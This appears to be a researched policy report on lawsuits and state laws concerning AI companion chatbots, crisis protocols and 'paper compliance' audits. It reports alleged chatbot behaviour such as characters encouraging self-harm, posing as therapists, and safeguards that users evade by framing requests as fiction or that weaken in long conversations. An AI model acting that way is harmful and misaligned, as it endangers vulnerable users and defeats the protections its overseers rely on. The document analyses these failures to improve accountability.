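Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. The case was the first by a state against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Coleman's main allegations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), are that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while it exposed them to sexual content and self-harm material, that some characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors, and that the company collected children's data without parental consent. He is seeking $2,000 per willful violation.

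An unredacted version of Kentucky's complaint, made public in October, describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, in which characters encouraged self-harm. Oberoi (2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) could not reproduce the behavior, but the company had added safeguards by then. A test in October 2026 can't show how the app behaved a year earlier, so the court will need logs from 2025 and, ideally, the version of the app in use then.

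Getting those records may now be harder. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer protection laws, but they can't simply collect a fine ahead of other creditors.

Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. The Illinois Attorney General explained that the company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and that a buyer could lift those restrictions. A buyer would still have to maintain the crisis protocols required by New York and California laws, because those laws bind whoever operates the chatbot.

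Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In September, its attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would go far beyond any state's crisis law. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model even if Florida loses.

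On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the suits and used the same outside lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver. They cite, among other things, the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and guardrails that users can easily get around. The alleged harms include promoting suicide or failing to discourage it, and giving bad medical and tax advice.

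None of these ten states was enforcing a companion chatbot law. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed one, but Tobey and colleagues list all three laws as taking effect in 2027. The attorneys general relied mostly on consumer protection laws that long predate chatbots. So an operator outside the twelve states with crisis laws still has reason to keep a working protocol.

### The legal theories

#### Defective design and failure to warn

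In a strict liability case, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, it's enough that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A family might argue that OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to end a conversation about planning a suicide, since the chatbot already refused many other requests.

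This theory works only if the court accepts that a chatbot is a product. Courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers strictly liable for the ideas in a book. Conway's distinction helps plaintiffs more when they complain about a missing helpline card or a classifier that ignores role-play, because these look like design defects. A character's remark that the user's life is hopeless looks more like an expressed idea, although the family could argue that the design defect was the lack of a filter to stop it.

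A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the company knew and didn't tell its users. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A parent who had known this earlier might have set a time limit or checked on a teenager who talked with ChatGPT for hours.

#### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the company had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to do so and thereby caused harm. Internal tests are therefore especially important. If the fantasy app's staff knew in May that the knight missed hints in Spanish and released an update without fixing the problem, a jury could easily find that careless. If they had tested Spanish properly and found no problem, the same missed message might be an accident for which nobody is liable.

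#### Deceptive practices

Consumer protection suits compare what a company told the public with what its product did. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, all eight October suits allege that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. A state generally doesn't have to prove the hardest part of a family's case, that the chatbot caused a death.

The deception theory also applies to published crisis protocols. If an operator's page promises to detect suicidal thoughts "in real time" but its classifier runs overnight, an attorney general could call the page deceptive, even in a state with no chatbot law. Vague promises reduce that risk, but they may not meet California's and Oregon's duty to publish details.

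### The defenses

#### Free speech and Section 230

Companies can argue that a chatbot's words are speech and that users have a right to receive them. Awarding damages for speech can violate the First Amendment, just as banning it can. The companies' argument is strongest where the plaintiff objects to a viewpoint, such as a character's bleak opinion of life, and weakest where the operator failed to display a crisis line's phone number. It is also weak against a claim of deceptive advertising, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech.

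Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network usually isn't liable for a user's post. But a chatbot's reply is composed by the company's own model, so the company looks at least partly responsible for creating it. Section 230 might be a stronger defense for an app where users write the characters. If the user who wrote a character had instructed it to mock anyone who felt suicidal, the operator could argue that this user provided the harmful part. The plaintiff would answer that the operator's model wrote every sentence the victim read.

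#### Causation

A plaintiff has to show that the death probably wouldn't have happened without the company's fault. Most people who die by suicide have several risk factors, and some of the users in these cases were ill before they started using the app. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve the defendant of liability, though they make exceptions when the defendant could foresee the suicide and had a duty to prevent it.

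NPR's report on the 29-year-old woman who confided only in ChatGPT shows how difficult this can be. Her parents chose not to sue. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. To prove this in court, she would have to show that her daughter would otherwise have told someone. OpenAI could also point to ChatGPT's referral to 988.

#### Breach of the terms of use

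OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use has some merit if a user deliberately disguises a dangerous request as fiction, because a company can't anticipate every trick. But minors can usually cancel contracts, and a product maker generally has to allow for misuse it can foresee. Teenagers using a chatbot without permission is very easy to foresee. The rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is an even weaker defense, because crisis protocols exist to protect people who are thinking about self-harm.

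#### No duty to act

A woman sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether OpenAI could have known depends on what its systems detected. Michigan Public (2026) reported that families suing over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to report it.

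An operator that detects a user in danger creates evidence that it knew about the risk. A company with no legal duty to look for such users might therefore be tempted not to. The state crisis laws remove much of that temptation, because in most of the twelve states an operator breaks the law if it doesn't try to recognize users at risk.

### What the flags in the Raine case could reveal

The Raines alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious Adam's conversations were but never ended them, according to Fortune (2025). By the family's count, the systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also alleged that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, when he died.

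If those figures are right, the classifier wasn't the weak part of the protocol, since even a 90% threshold would have caught 23 messages from one boy. The questions for the court are who or what received the flags, whether anyone had set a number of flags at which the system must do more, and whether OpenAI had considered and rejected such a step. The answers can only come from internal documents.

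OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals can also be true. Under the reporting rules described earlier, those referrals would make the protocol look good. The total in California's annual report could be up to 100 higher because of them. Colorado's proposed measure of referral accuracy would count each referral as correct because the user was at risk. Neither figure would show that the same person had needed help repeatedly.

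An operator could find such cases without waiting for a lawsuit if it counted flagged users instead of flagged messages. For example, it could list everyone flagged on three or more days after a first referral and have a clinician review what the chatbot did next. Oregon's requirement for a further intervention is aimed at these users.

Neither side's figures have been tested in cross-examination. They come from one case, which the family's lawyers chose to bring because it was so serious, so they can't show how often ChatGPT fails. A court could order OpenAI to produce a wider sample, but it would have to weigh that against the privacy of thousands of people uninvolved in the case.

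### Whether anyone has used the new chatbot laws

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public lawsuits under California's SB 243 and no public penalties under New York's Article 47. New York's attorney general may be investigating a company without having announced it.

Timing explains much of this. Of the twelve laws, only New York's, California's and Hawaii's are in force. Sewell Setzer died in 2024 and Adam Raine in April 2025, before any of them took effect, and courts don't normally apply a new duty to earlier conduct. The November 2025 suits were filed one day after New York's law took effect and almost two months before California's did.

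Most of the suits concern ChatGPT, and OpenAI could dispute that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. A family suing under SB 243 would have to win that argument before it could collect the law's minimum of $1,000 per violation, which matters little in a wrongful death case that may be worth millions.

The minimum award matters more in class actions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says the private right of action could lead to significant claims for damages. If 10,000 users each proved one violation and an actual injury, the operator would owe at least $10 million.

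### A crisis protocol as the measure of reasonable care

The chatbot laws could have their greatest effect in ordinary negligence cases. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can use a broken statute to show carelessness. A California court will presume that a defendant was negligent if four conditions hold:

1. The defendant violated a statute.
2. The violation caused the injury.
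3. The legislature wrote the statute to prevent that kind of injury.
4. The injured person belongs to the group that the statute protects.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

Four of the coordinated suits against OpenAI already use this doctrine, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. They rely on the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. The word "deliberately" makes this difficult, because the families may have to show that a company, not just its software, meant to encourage a death. SB 243 would be much easier to use because a company can violate it by failing to maintain a protocol, even if it meant no harm.

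Suppose the fantasy app's update disables its referrals for ten days. On the fourth day, a user in California tells the knight she wants to die, sees no helpline, and injures herself that night. The third and fourth conditions are easy to meet. The first depends on whether a ten-day fault means the company had stopped maintaining its protocol, which no court has decided.

The second condition could defeat her claim, because she has to show that a referral would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the missing card were her only complaint, the company could cite the Koko users' reluctance to contact crisis services and argue that she probably would have ignored the card. She would have a better chance if she had called a helpline before, or if the knight had also encouraged her to hurt herself.

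The less effective crisis referrals are, the harder it is to win damages from an operator that fails to provide them. New York's daily penalties avoid this problem because they don't depend on harm.

#### Whether following the law is a defense

An operator can use its full compliance with SB 243 as evidence that it was careful, but compliance alone probably won't win the case, because American courts usually treat a safety statute as a minimum. SB 243's duties are also "cumulative" and don't relieve operators of obligations under other laws, as Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* explains.

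An operator whose chatbot shows the 988 number every time a user mentions suicide may comply fully with California's rule on referrals. But if one user sees the number 100 times in four months, a jury could still decide that a reasonable company would have tried something else by the tenth time. The plaintiff could cite competitors' measures, such as Google's hotline button that stays on the screen or OpenAI's alerts to a trusted contact, to show that stronger steps were possible.

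In negligence cases, courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a safeguard added after a death to prove that the company was at fault earlier. Some companies may still worry that adding one will look like an admission, and California does allow such evidence in strict liability cases. But an operator that left a known fault in place to avoid creating this evidence would be in a far worse position after the next injury.

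### Challenges to the laws

No company or trade group seems to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court yet. In cases about social media and other kinds of AI, judges are already considering the arguments a challenger might use, and the results are mixed.

#### Compelled and restricted speech

A crisis referral is a message that the state requires a private company to deliver. The trade association NetChoice (2026) is fighting a Minnesota law that requires mental health warnings on social media. It argues that the government can't force companies to express its preferred message, and cites a federal judge's 2025 decision to block a similar Colorado law, which Colorado has appealed. In November 2026, NetChoice also sued New York over warning labels. Foster (2026) writes in *NetChoice Sues New York* that the labels would turn websites into the state's mouthpieces.

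The duty to refer users to crisis services is easier to defend in court than a warning label, because courts give states more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures. A crisis line's phone number is such a disclosure, and it goes only to a user who has just mentioned suicide. A warning label tells every user that the product may be bad for them, which the company disputes.

A challenger's best reply would be that a state's freedom to require disclosures covers facts about a company's own services, and 988 is run by someone else. The Supreme Court relied partly on that distinction in 2018, when it ruled against a California law requiring pregnancy clinics to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. A helpline for people in danger is far less contentious than abortion, and a state could argue that a short referral is the least intrusive way to save lives.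 The referral duty would probably survive, but a rule that dictated a long government script might not.

The duties to prevent harmful content are more vulnerable to legal challenge. SB 243's clause on preventing content about suicide or self-harm could cover a serious novel or a support group's leaflet. An adult writer could argue that the law pushes companies to censor her. California could answer that the law requires only a protocol and leaves room for fiction. Oregon's wording is safer, and more useful to operators, because it specifies content that encourages suicide or self-harm.

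Laws that prohibit harmful design features have had mixed results in court. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against platform features that companies know can cause harm, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). New York's list of prohibited features for minors could face the same objection.

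Two appeals courts have been more sympathetic to the states. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned large parts of an order that had blocked California's design code for children's online privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). That court's rulings bind federal judges in five of the twelve states with chatbot laws: California, Hawaii, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. In June, the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. A post on Techdirt, where Masnick and Gellis write about technology law, criticized the judges for relying on one-sided horror stories about social media's effects on children.

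#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution prevents states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. A chatbot company might argue that twelve different crisis laws violate these limits. The argument looks weak because the laws treat companies the same wherever they are based, and because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though it forced farmers in other states to change how they raised pigs.

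An operator's strongest argument against these laws would be that it can't obey two states' laws at once. This would be hard to show for crisis referrals, because no state forbids showing a user the 988 number. It would be easier to show for rules on memory or age checks, where one state may require an operator to keep information that another requires it to discard.

#### Federal override

In January 2026, the Justice Department set up the task force that President Trump had ordered to challenge state AI laws, but the task force can't block a law on its own. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer a state law to the task force, then the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law.

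Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department intervened two weeks later. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by encouraging companies to treat people differently based on race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Colorado had suspended enforcement and replaced the law with a narrower one. The department's argument wouldn't work against a crisis protocol, because a protocol offers everyone the same phone number.

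#### The deadline for a challenge

A company that wants to block a law before it takes effect also has to sue early. xAI waited nearly three months after Minnesota banned AI tools that create fake nude images, then asked for an emergency order three days before the ban began. The judge refused, and later denied a longer-lasting order mainly because of the delay, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Companies have known for months that the Colorado, Oregon and Washington chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so an operator that seeks a last-minute court order should still have its protocol ready.

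## How an operator can comply on paper while the protocol fails

An operator can write its protocol before the deadline, publish it, file every report on time and still leave suicidal users without help. This is paper compliance, in which a company meets a rule's documentation requirements but the protection lawmakers wanted doesn't work. It can result from a deliberate effort to mislead the regulator, but also from a team changing a setting to reduce complaints or testing whichever version is easiest to test.

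### Nine routes to paper compliance

In the table, "partly documented" means the weakness has appeared in a chatbot, in published tests or in lobbying over the laws, but no public evidence shows an operator using it to meet a crisis duty. "Inferred" means the rules leave room for the problem but no public example seems to exist. None of the nine weaknesses is fully documented, which isn't surprising when only three of the twelve state laws are in force.

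| Route | Rule that permits it | Sign | Evidence that would expose it | Status for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The protocol exists, but the product doesn't follow it | New York and California require a protocol but don't expressly require it to work every time | Days with normal traffic and no referrals | Daily logs; messages sent from ordinary accounts | Partly documented |
| Nearly everyone sees the banner | California and Washington ask for a referral count but not for its accuracy | Many referrals, few contacts with a helpline | Clinicians' review of a sample of referrals | Inferred |
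| The operator raises the threshold to improve referral accuracy | Colorado's August draft asks for accuracy but sets no maximum miss rate | Accuracy rises while referrals fall | Threshold history; review of unflagged conversations | Inferred |
| The operator tunes the product to a known test | Adam's Law allows reliance on public benchmarks alone if the operator explains why | High scores on the public test, lower ones on new scenarios | Scenarios the operator has never seen | Inferred |
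| The test covers the bare model, not the app | Adam's Law doesn't require the auditor to send the chatbot a message | The test report names a model but no app version or character | The same scenarios on consumer accounts | Partly documented |
| The approved version is no longer in use | Adam's Law requires an audit every two years, and sooner only if the operator finds a greater risk to children | The audit is older than the current release | Release log; a retest | Inferred |
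| Short scripts miss harm that arises in long conversations | The New York, California and Oregon crisis laws set no length for tests | Tests of a few messages, users who chat for hours | Long simulated conversations; samples of long real ones | Partly documented |
| The product falls outside the definition | New York and Oregon cover only bots with all three listed behaviors | A redesign shortly before the law takes effect, while users go on confiding in the bot | Internal messages about the redesign; the app itself | Partly documented |
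| The company judges "reasonable measures" by its own standard | New York requires "reasonable efforts"; Colorado requires "reasonable measures" for minors | Perfect results on measures that the company defined | Rejected proposals; competitors' safeguards; clinicians' ratings | Inferred |

These signs justify an investigation but don't prove that the protocol is failing. For example, accuracy can rise while referrals fall because the operator has bought a better classifier or because it has set a stricter threshold for flagging conversations. Only a review of unflagged conversations would show which explanation is correct.

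An operator can also show a crisis banner to everyone. In the example app with 1,000,000 conversations a month, the banner would reach all 1,500 people at risk, so the operator could report a sensitivity of 100%. But only 0.15% of the banners would go to someone in danger, and users who see the same message every evening will probably stop reading it. The report California requires would include the very large number of banners without revealing either problem. An earlier version of SB 243 would have revealed more. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred, whether the user expressed it or the chatbot prompted it.

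A model maker's good test results don't show that an operator has met its own duty. According to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, all the state chatbot laws regulate the company that offers the bot to the public, whichever model it uses. Even if the model scored well, a character the company builds on it, such as a knight, could stay in role and fail to help a user who discloses a suicide plan.

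An investigator can expose most of these routes fairly easily. Someone with a phone can discover that nobody follows the protocol, and a release log is enough to show that an audit is out of date. Three routes are harder to detect because every document the operator produces may be accurate: running short tests on a chatbot that people use for hours, relying on a definition that leaves the product out, and meeting a standard that the company sets for itself.

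### Short tests of long conversations

Suppose the fantasy app's operator tests the knight with three-message scripts, and each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, for example by agreeing that the user's life is hopeless. About 0.3% of the tests will contain such a reply, so the operator can truthfully report that about 99.7% of its test conversations were safe.

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a user who receives 200 replies in one evening has an 18% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). This assumes the risk stays constant all evening. If it rises to 1% per reply after the first 50, the chance is 79%. Both figures are probably too high because errors tend to cluster. The three-message test would look equally good in either case, because it ends before the risk rises.

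Relying on short tests is the route with the best evidence behind it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and tests with simulated users found more concerning behavior as conversations went on. There is no public evidence that an operator chose short tests to hide this problem. They are also cheaper and easier to repeat, which is reason enough to choose them.

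A ten-minute test can look sensible if most users chat only briefly. A regulator could therefore ask the operator for the lengths of its test conversations and its users' conversations, including the longest 1%. If the longest test has ten messages and the longest 1% of user conversations have more than 400, the regulator can tell without reading any chats that the operator hasn't tested the protocol in conversations that long.

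Audits of social media have a related weakness. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined four audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, required by the European Union's Digital Services Act. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, which mostly establish that a control exists and works when inspected. This is much less reasonable for a recommendation system that keeps learning from new data than for a payment system that will probably work the same way next week. TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't tell whether users' settings had worked throughout the year under review.

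The researchers recommend simulating users and observing how the system responds over time, much as chatbot testers do. They illustrate the method but don't show that it would improve enforcement. Still, it checks the right thing, because a written referral policy doesn't show an inspector how the chatbot will respond 200 replies into a conversation.

### Products outside the definition

An operator whose product falls outside a law's definition owes no protocol, report or explanation under that law. It may not have to change the product to be exempt. It can conclude that the definition doesn't cover the product, and neither New York's crisis law nor California's requires a company that considers itself exempt to tell the state.

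Companies can also try to influence the definition before a bill passes. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 on similar chatbot bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All of them, except Georgia's, exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have left out popular products from Meta and Google. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska but didn't answer questions about whether it had helped write the exemptions. An official at Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted.

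Colorado, Hawaii and Idaho later enacted their bills. The March texts were not final, so an operator there would need to check whether the exemption survived. Narrow definitions also come from outside industry. A 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly recommended that another chatbot bill, AB 1988, use the definition in New York's law.

#### What happened with New York City's hiring law

New York City already has a law that leaves companies to decide whether it covers them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants to obtain an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

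The 95% of employers that posted no audit did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool carries enough weight in the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. The share of covered employers that posted an audit could be as high as 90% if 20 of the 391 used a covered tool, but at most 9% if 200 did. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

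Some of the missing audits probably exist. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The law doesn't penalize a biased result, but a published one could help an applicant sue under other laws. Only nine of the 386 comparisons between groups in the published audits fell below the 80% ratio that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. Either the tools were unusually fair or employers were more willing to publish favorable results. Chatbot operators have the same incentive to withhold unfavorable test results wherever a plaintiff could use them against the operator.

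Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 of the audits that employers did publish and found that missing information about applicants' race and sex could have concealed many poor results. A crisis test could hide failures in the same way if it left out languages that the operator's clinicians don't speak. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. A state that requires operators to publish their protocols should also require them to keep the old versions online, with dates.

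The city also enforced the law badly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

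These numbers make the worry about chatbot laws more credible, but an attorney general could challenge a false exemption much more easily than the city could. An applicant can't see how heavily an employer weighs a computer's score, whereas anyone can open a companion app and find out whether it remembers yesterday's conversation and asks how they feel. A challenge would be easier still if the law required any operator claiming an exemption to file a signed page explaining why. That would take the company an hour or two and give the state a specific statement to check.

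### Standards that a company sets for itself

Even when a law clearly applies, the operator is the first to decide what undefined terms such as "evidence-based methods" and "reasonable efforts" mean.

Suppose an operator promises to escalate every "severe" case and defines a case as severe only if the user names a method, a place and a time. Clinicians would consider 100 of its users this month to be in severe danger, but only ten meet the definition. The operator escalates all ten and reports that it responded to 100% of severe cases. The report is accurate, but the other 90 users received only a phone number. Colorado's August draft would make this harder because it ties severity to an evidence-based method, but the operator would still choose that method.

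#### What European auditors accepted

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditors are supposed to assess whether a company complies with the law, but they have often assessed its compliance with its own interpretation of the law instead.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that the accounting firm EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. For Facebook, EY used the wording of the Digital Services Act as its test and added Meta's definition wherever Meta had defined a term. For example, Facebook had to handle certain complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta defined as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta a definition was inadequate.

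Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. According to Solarova and colleagues, Meta's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors reported that the platform distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but they published no figures. Both companies passed, while TikTok received worse conclusions on the points where its auditors admitted that they lacked evidence.

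Four public reports are a small sample, and the auditors may have had better evidence in confidential appendices. But if auditors who admit a gap give worse ratings than those who don't mention one, a company has a good reason to prefer auditors who don't mention gaps. A chatbot audit that lists no limitations therefore deserves more suspicion than one that lists many.

Other researchers found similar problems. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms' duties on influencer advertising. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors interpreted the duties differently. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) studied the audits of 19 services and found significant difficulties in verifying platforms' disclosures about themselves.

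#### Did the results improve?

On average, companies met more than 85% of the requirements in the first round, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% in the second round, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%.

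Those figures can't show whether the platforms became safer or merely better at satisfying auditors. The group of platforms also changed between the rounds, and KPMG is itself one of the auditors. The auditors were still willing to find fault, giving 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025.

In 2025, 43% of the audit reports were negative on the duty to inform people promptly about decisions on content they had reported and how to appeal, but none was negative on recommendation systems. An auditor can check whether a notice was prompt by comparing its date with the date of the decision, but to judge a recommendation system, the auditor would have to investigate how it behaves. Holznagel quotes EY declining to express any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

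Because a crisis classifier is also an algorithm, an audit with the same disclaimer could confirm that the operator published its protocol on time but would give no assurance that the classifier recognizes a suicidal user. This kind of audit is most likely to verify concrete duties, such as showing a working crisis number within one reply of a user's explicit disclosure.

A company can also replace an auditor it doesn't like. X, formerly Twitter, was the only company to receive negative opinions on its management of major risks in the first round. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X declined to carry out the recommendations of its auditor, FTI Consulting, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed an industry guideline and gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. According to KPMG, X received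 no negative opinions on the other duties.

X may have had other reasons for the change, and regular rotation can protect an auditor's independence. Only one other of the 19 companies, AliExpress, changed its auditor between the rounds. A simple safeguard for chatbot audits would be to require operators that change auditors to publish the old findings beside the new ones and explain what they did about each.

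In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which puts it under the act's strictest rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so it will need one of these audits every year. If its auditor accepts OpenAI's own definition of a risk to users' health or refuses to assess the algorithm, the same problem will recur with a product that many people consult in a crisis.

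#### When courts accept the symbols

The same problem arose earlier under civil rights law. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 American organizations to examine how employers responded to civil rights laws that didn't specify what compliance meant. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which were visible signs of attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted.

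Courts then began to rely on those signs. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal decisions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of such policies as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, so employers in effect helped define the law that applied to them.

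Something similar could happen with crisis protocols. If every large operator shows a banner with the 988 number and does nothing more, a judge deciding what is reasonable may look at industry practice and conclude that a banner is enough. This is an inference from employment law, since no court has ruled on the question for chatbots. Plaintiffs could avoid this outcome by repeating a conversation with a chatbot hundreds of times to show how often the protocol fails, which nobody can do with a promotion decision.

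### The dispute over Colorado's wording

Parents in Colorado fear that companies will set their own standard. Lori Schott, whose daughter died by suicide in 2020 after becoming addicted to social media, told reporters in October that the words "technically feasible" in the chatbot act gave technology companies a "get-out-of-jail card". She argued that companies won't provide a safeguard if it isn't technically feasible, and that families will have no legal remedy. Wilson also reported that the bill's sponsors defended the wording by comparing it with the duties of landlords and of companies that hold private data. Healthier Colorado, which led the campaign for the bill, called the law the strongest in the country but said it had wanted more.

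Tobey and colleagues explain that "technically feasible measures" applies to sexual content shown to minors, and "reasonable measures" to responses that simulate emotional dependence or isolate a minor from real-world support. Neither of these disputed phrases directly governs the crisis referral. But a weak "reasonable measures" standard could still undermine the protocol, because a teenager whose chatbot has become her only confidant may be less willing to call a stranger at a helpline.

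The parents' concern is partly addressed in the August draft. The attorney general would judge whether measures were adequate by considering which safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had tested and monitored its product, fixed problems and documented this work. An operator couldn't easily call its measures reasonable if a competitor of the same size had a better safeguard that worked. But these are factors to weigh, not minimum requirements, so a company with thorough records and a mediocre product might still persuade an official that its measures were adequate.

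Business groups, by contrast, want lighter reporting, more time and objective criteria. Their concern is reasonable because a small company can't know in advance how much testing an official will consider effective. Parents and companies are partly complaining about the same vagueness. The state could address part of both complaints by setting a few fixed requirements, such as a working referral in every supported language and on every supported device, and keeping the flexible standard for questions on which clinicians disagree.

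### Why written duties are still worth having

Documentary duties are still useful. The comptroller could find 17 potential problems in New York City only because the law had made employers post their audits. FTI's criticisms of X remain public even though X changed auditors. A bad definition is also easier to criticize once a company has had to write it down. Without the European audits, users would not know that Meta considered 72 hours timely.

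Publication also helps people who never deal with the company. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library of the European reports, where anyone can search across companies and years and find the original page. New York City has no central collection of its bias audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for them. If an American state gathered operators' protocols in one place, researchers could quickly compare all of them.

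An attorney general can also check a written promise against the operator's logs, and a false promise can support a deception claim. This may tempt companies to promise as little as possible, so a publication requirement should specify what the page must cover.

Written protocols make it easier for employees to speak up. If an engineer only believes that the chatbot is unsafe, managers can disagree. They have much less to argue about if the protocol requires a referral in every language and the engineer has a log showing none in Spanish since March. A regulator or journalist could also start an investigation with those two documents.

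Small operators may benefit most from the law. Before it, the fantasy app's five employees might never have discussed what the knight should do when a user wants to die. To write a protocol, they have to decide who checks the alerts at night, which helpline a user in Oregon should see and what happens if the classifier stops working. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies covered by SB 243 to test their protocols, agree on a definition of "referral" and keep audit trails. The act doesn't spell out all of these steps, but a company that has to report a number each year will find it hard to avoid them.

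A crisis protocol that names the employee who must investigate missed cases, and gives that person the authority to stop a release, is likely to do more than annual staff training. The evidence for this is by analogy, from research on employers' diversity programs. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. The broadest gains came where the employer had made a person or committee responsible for results.

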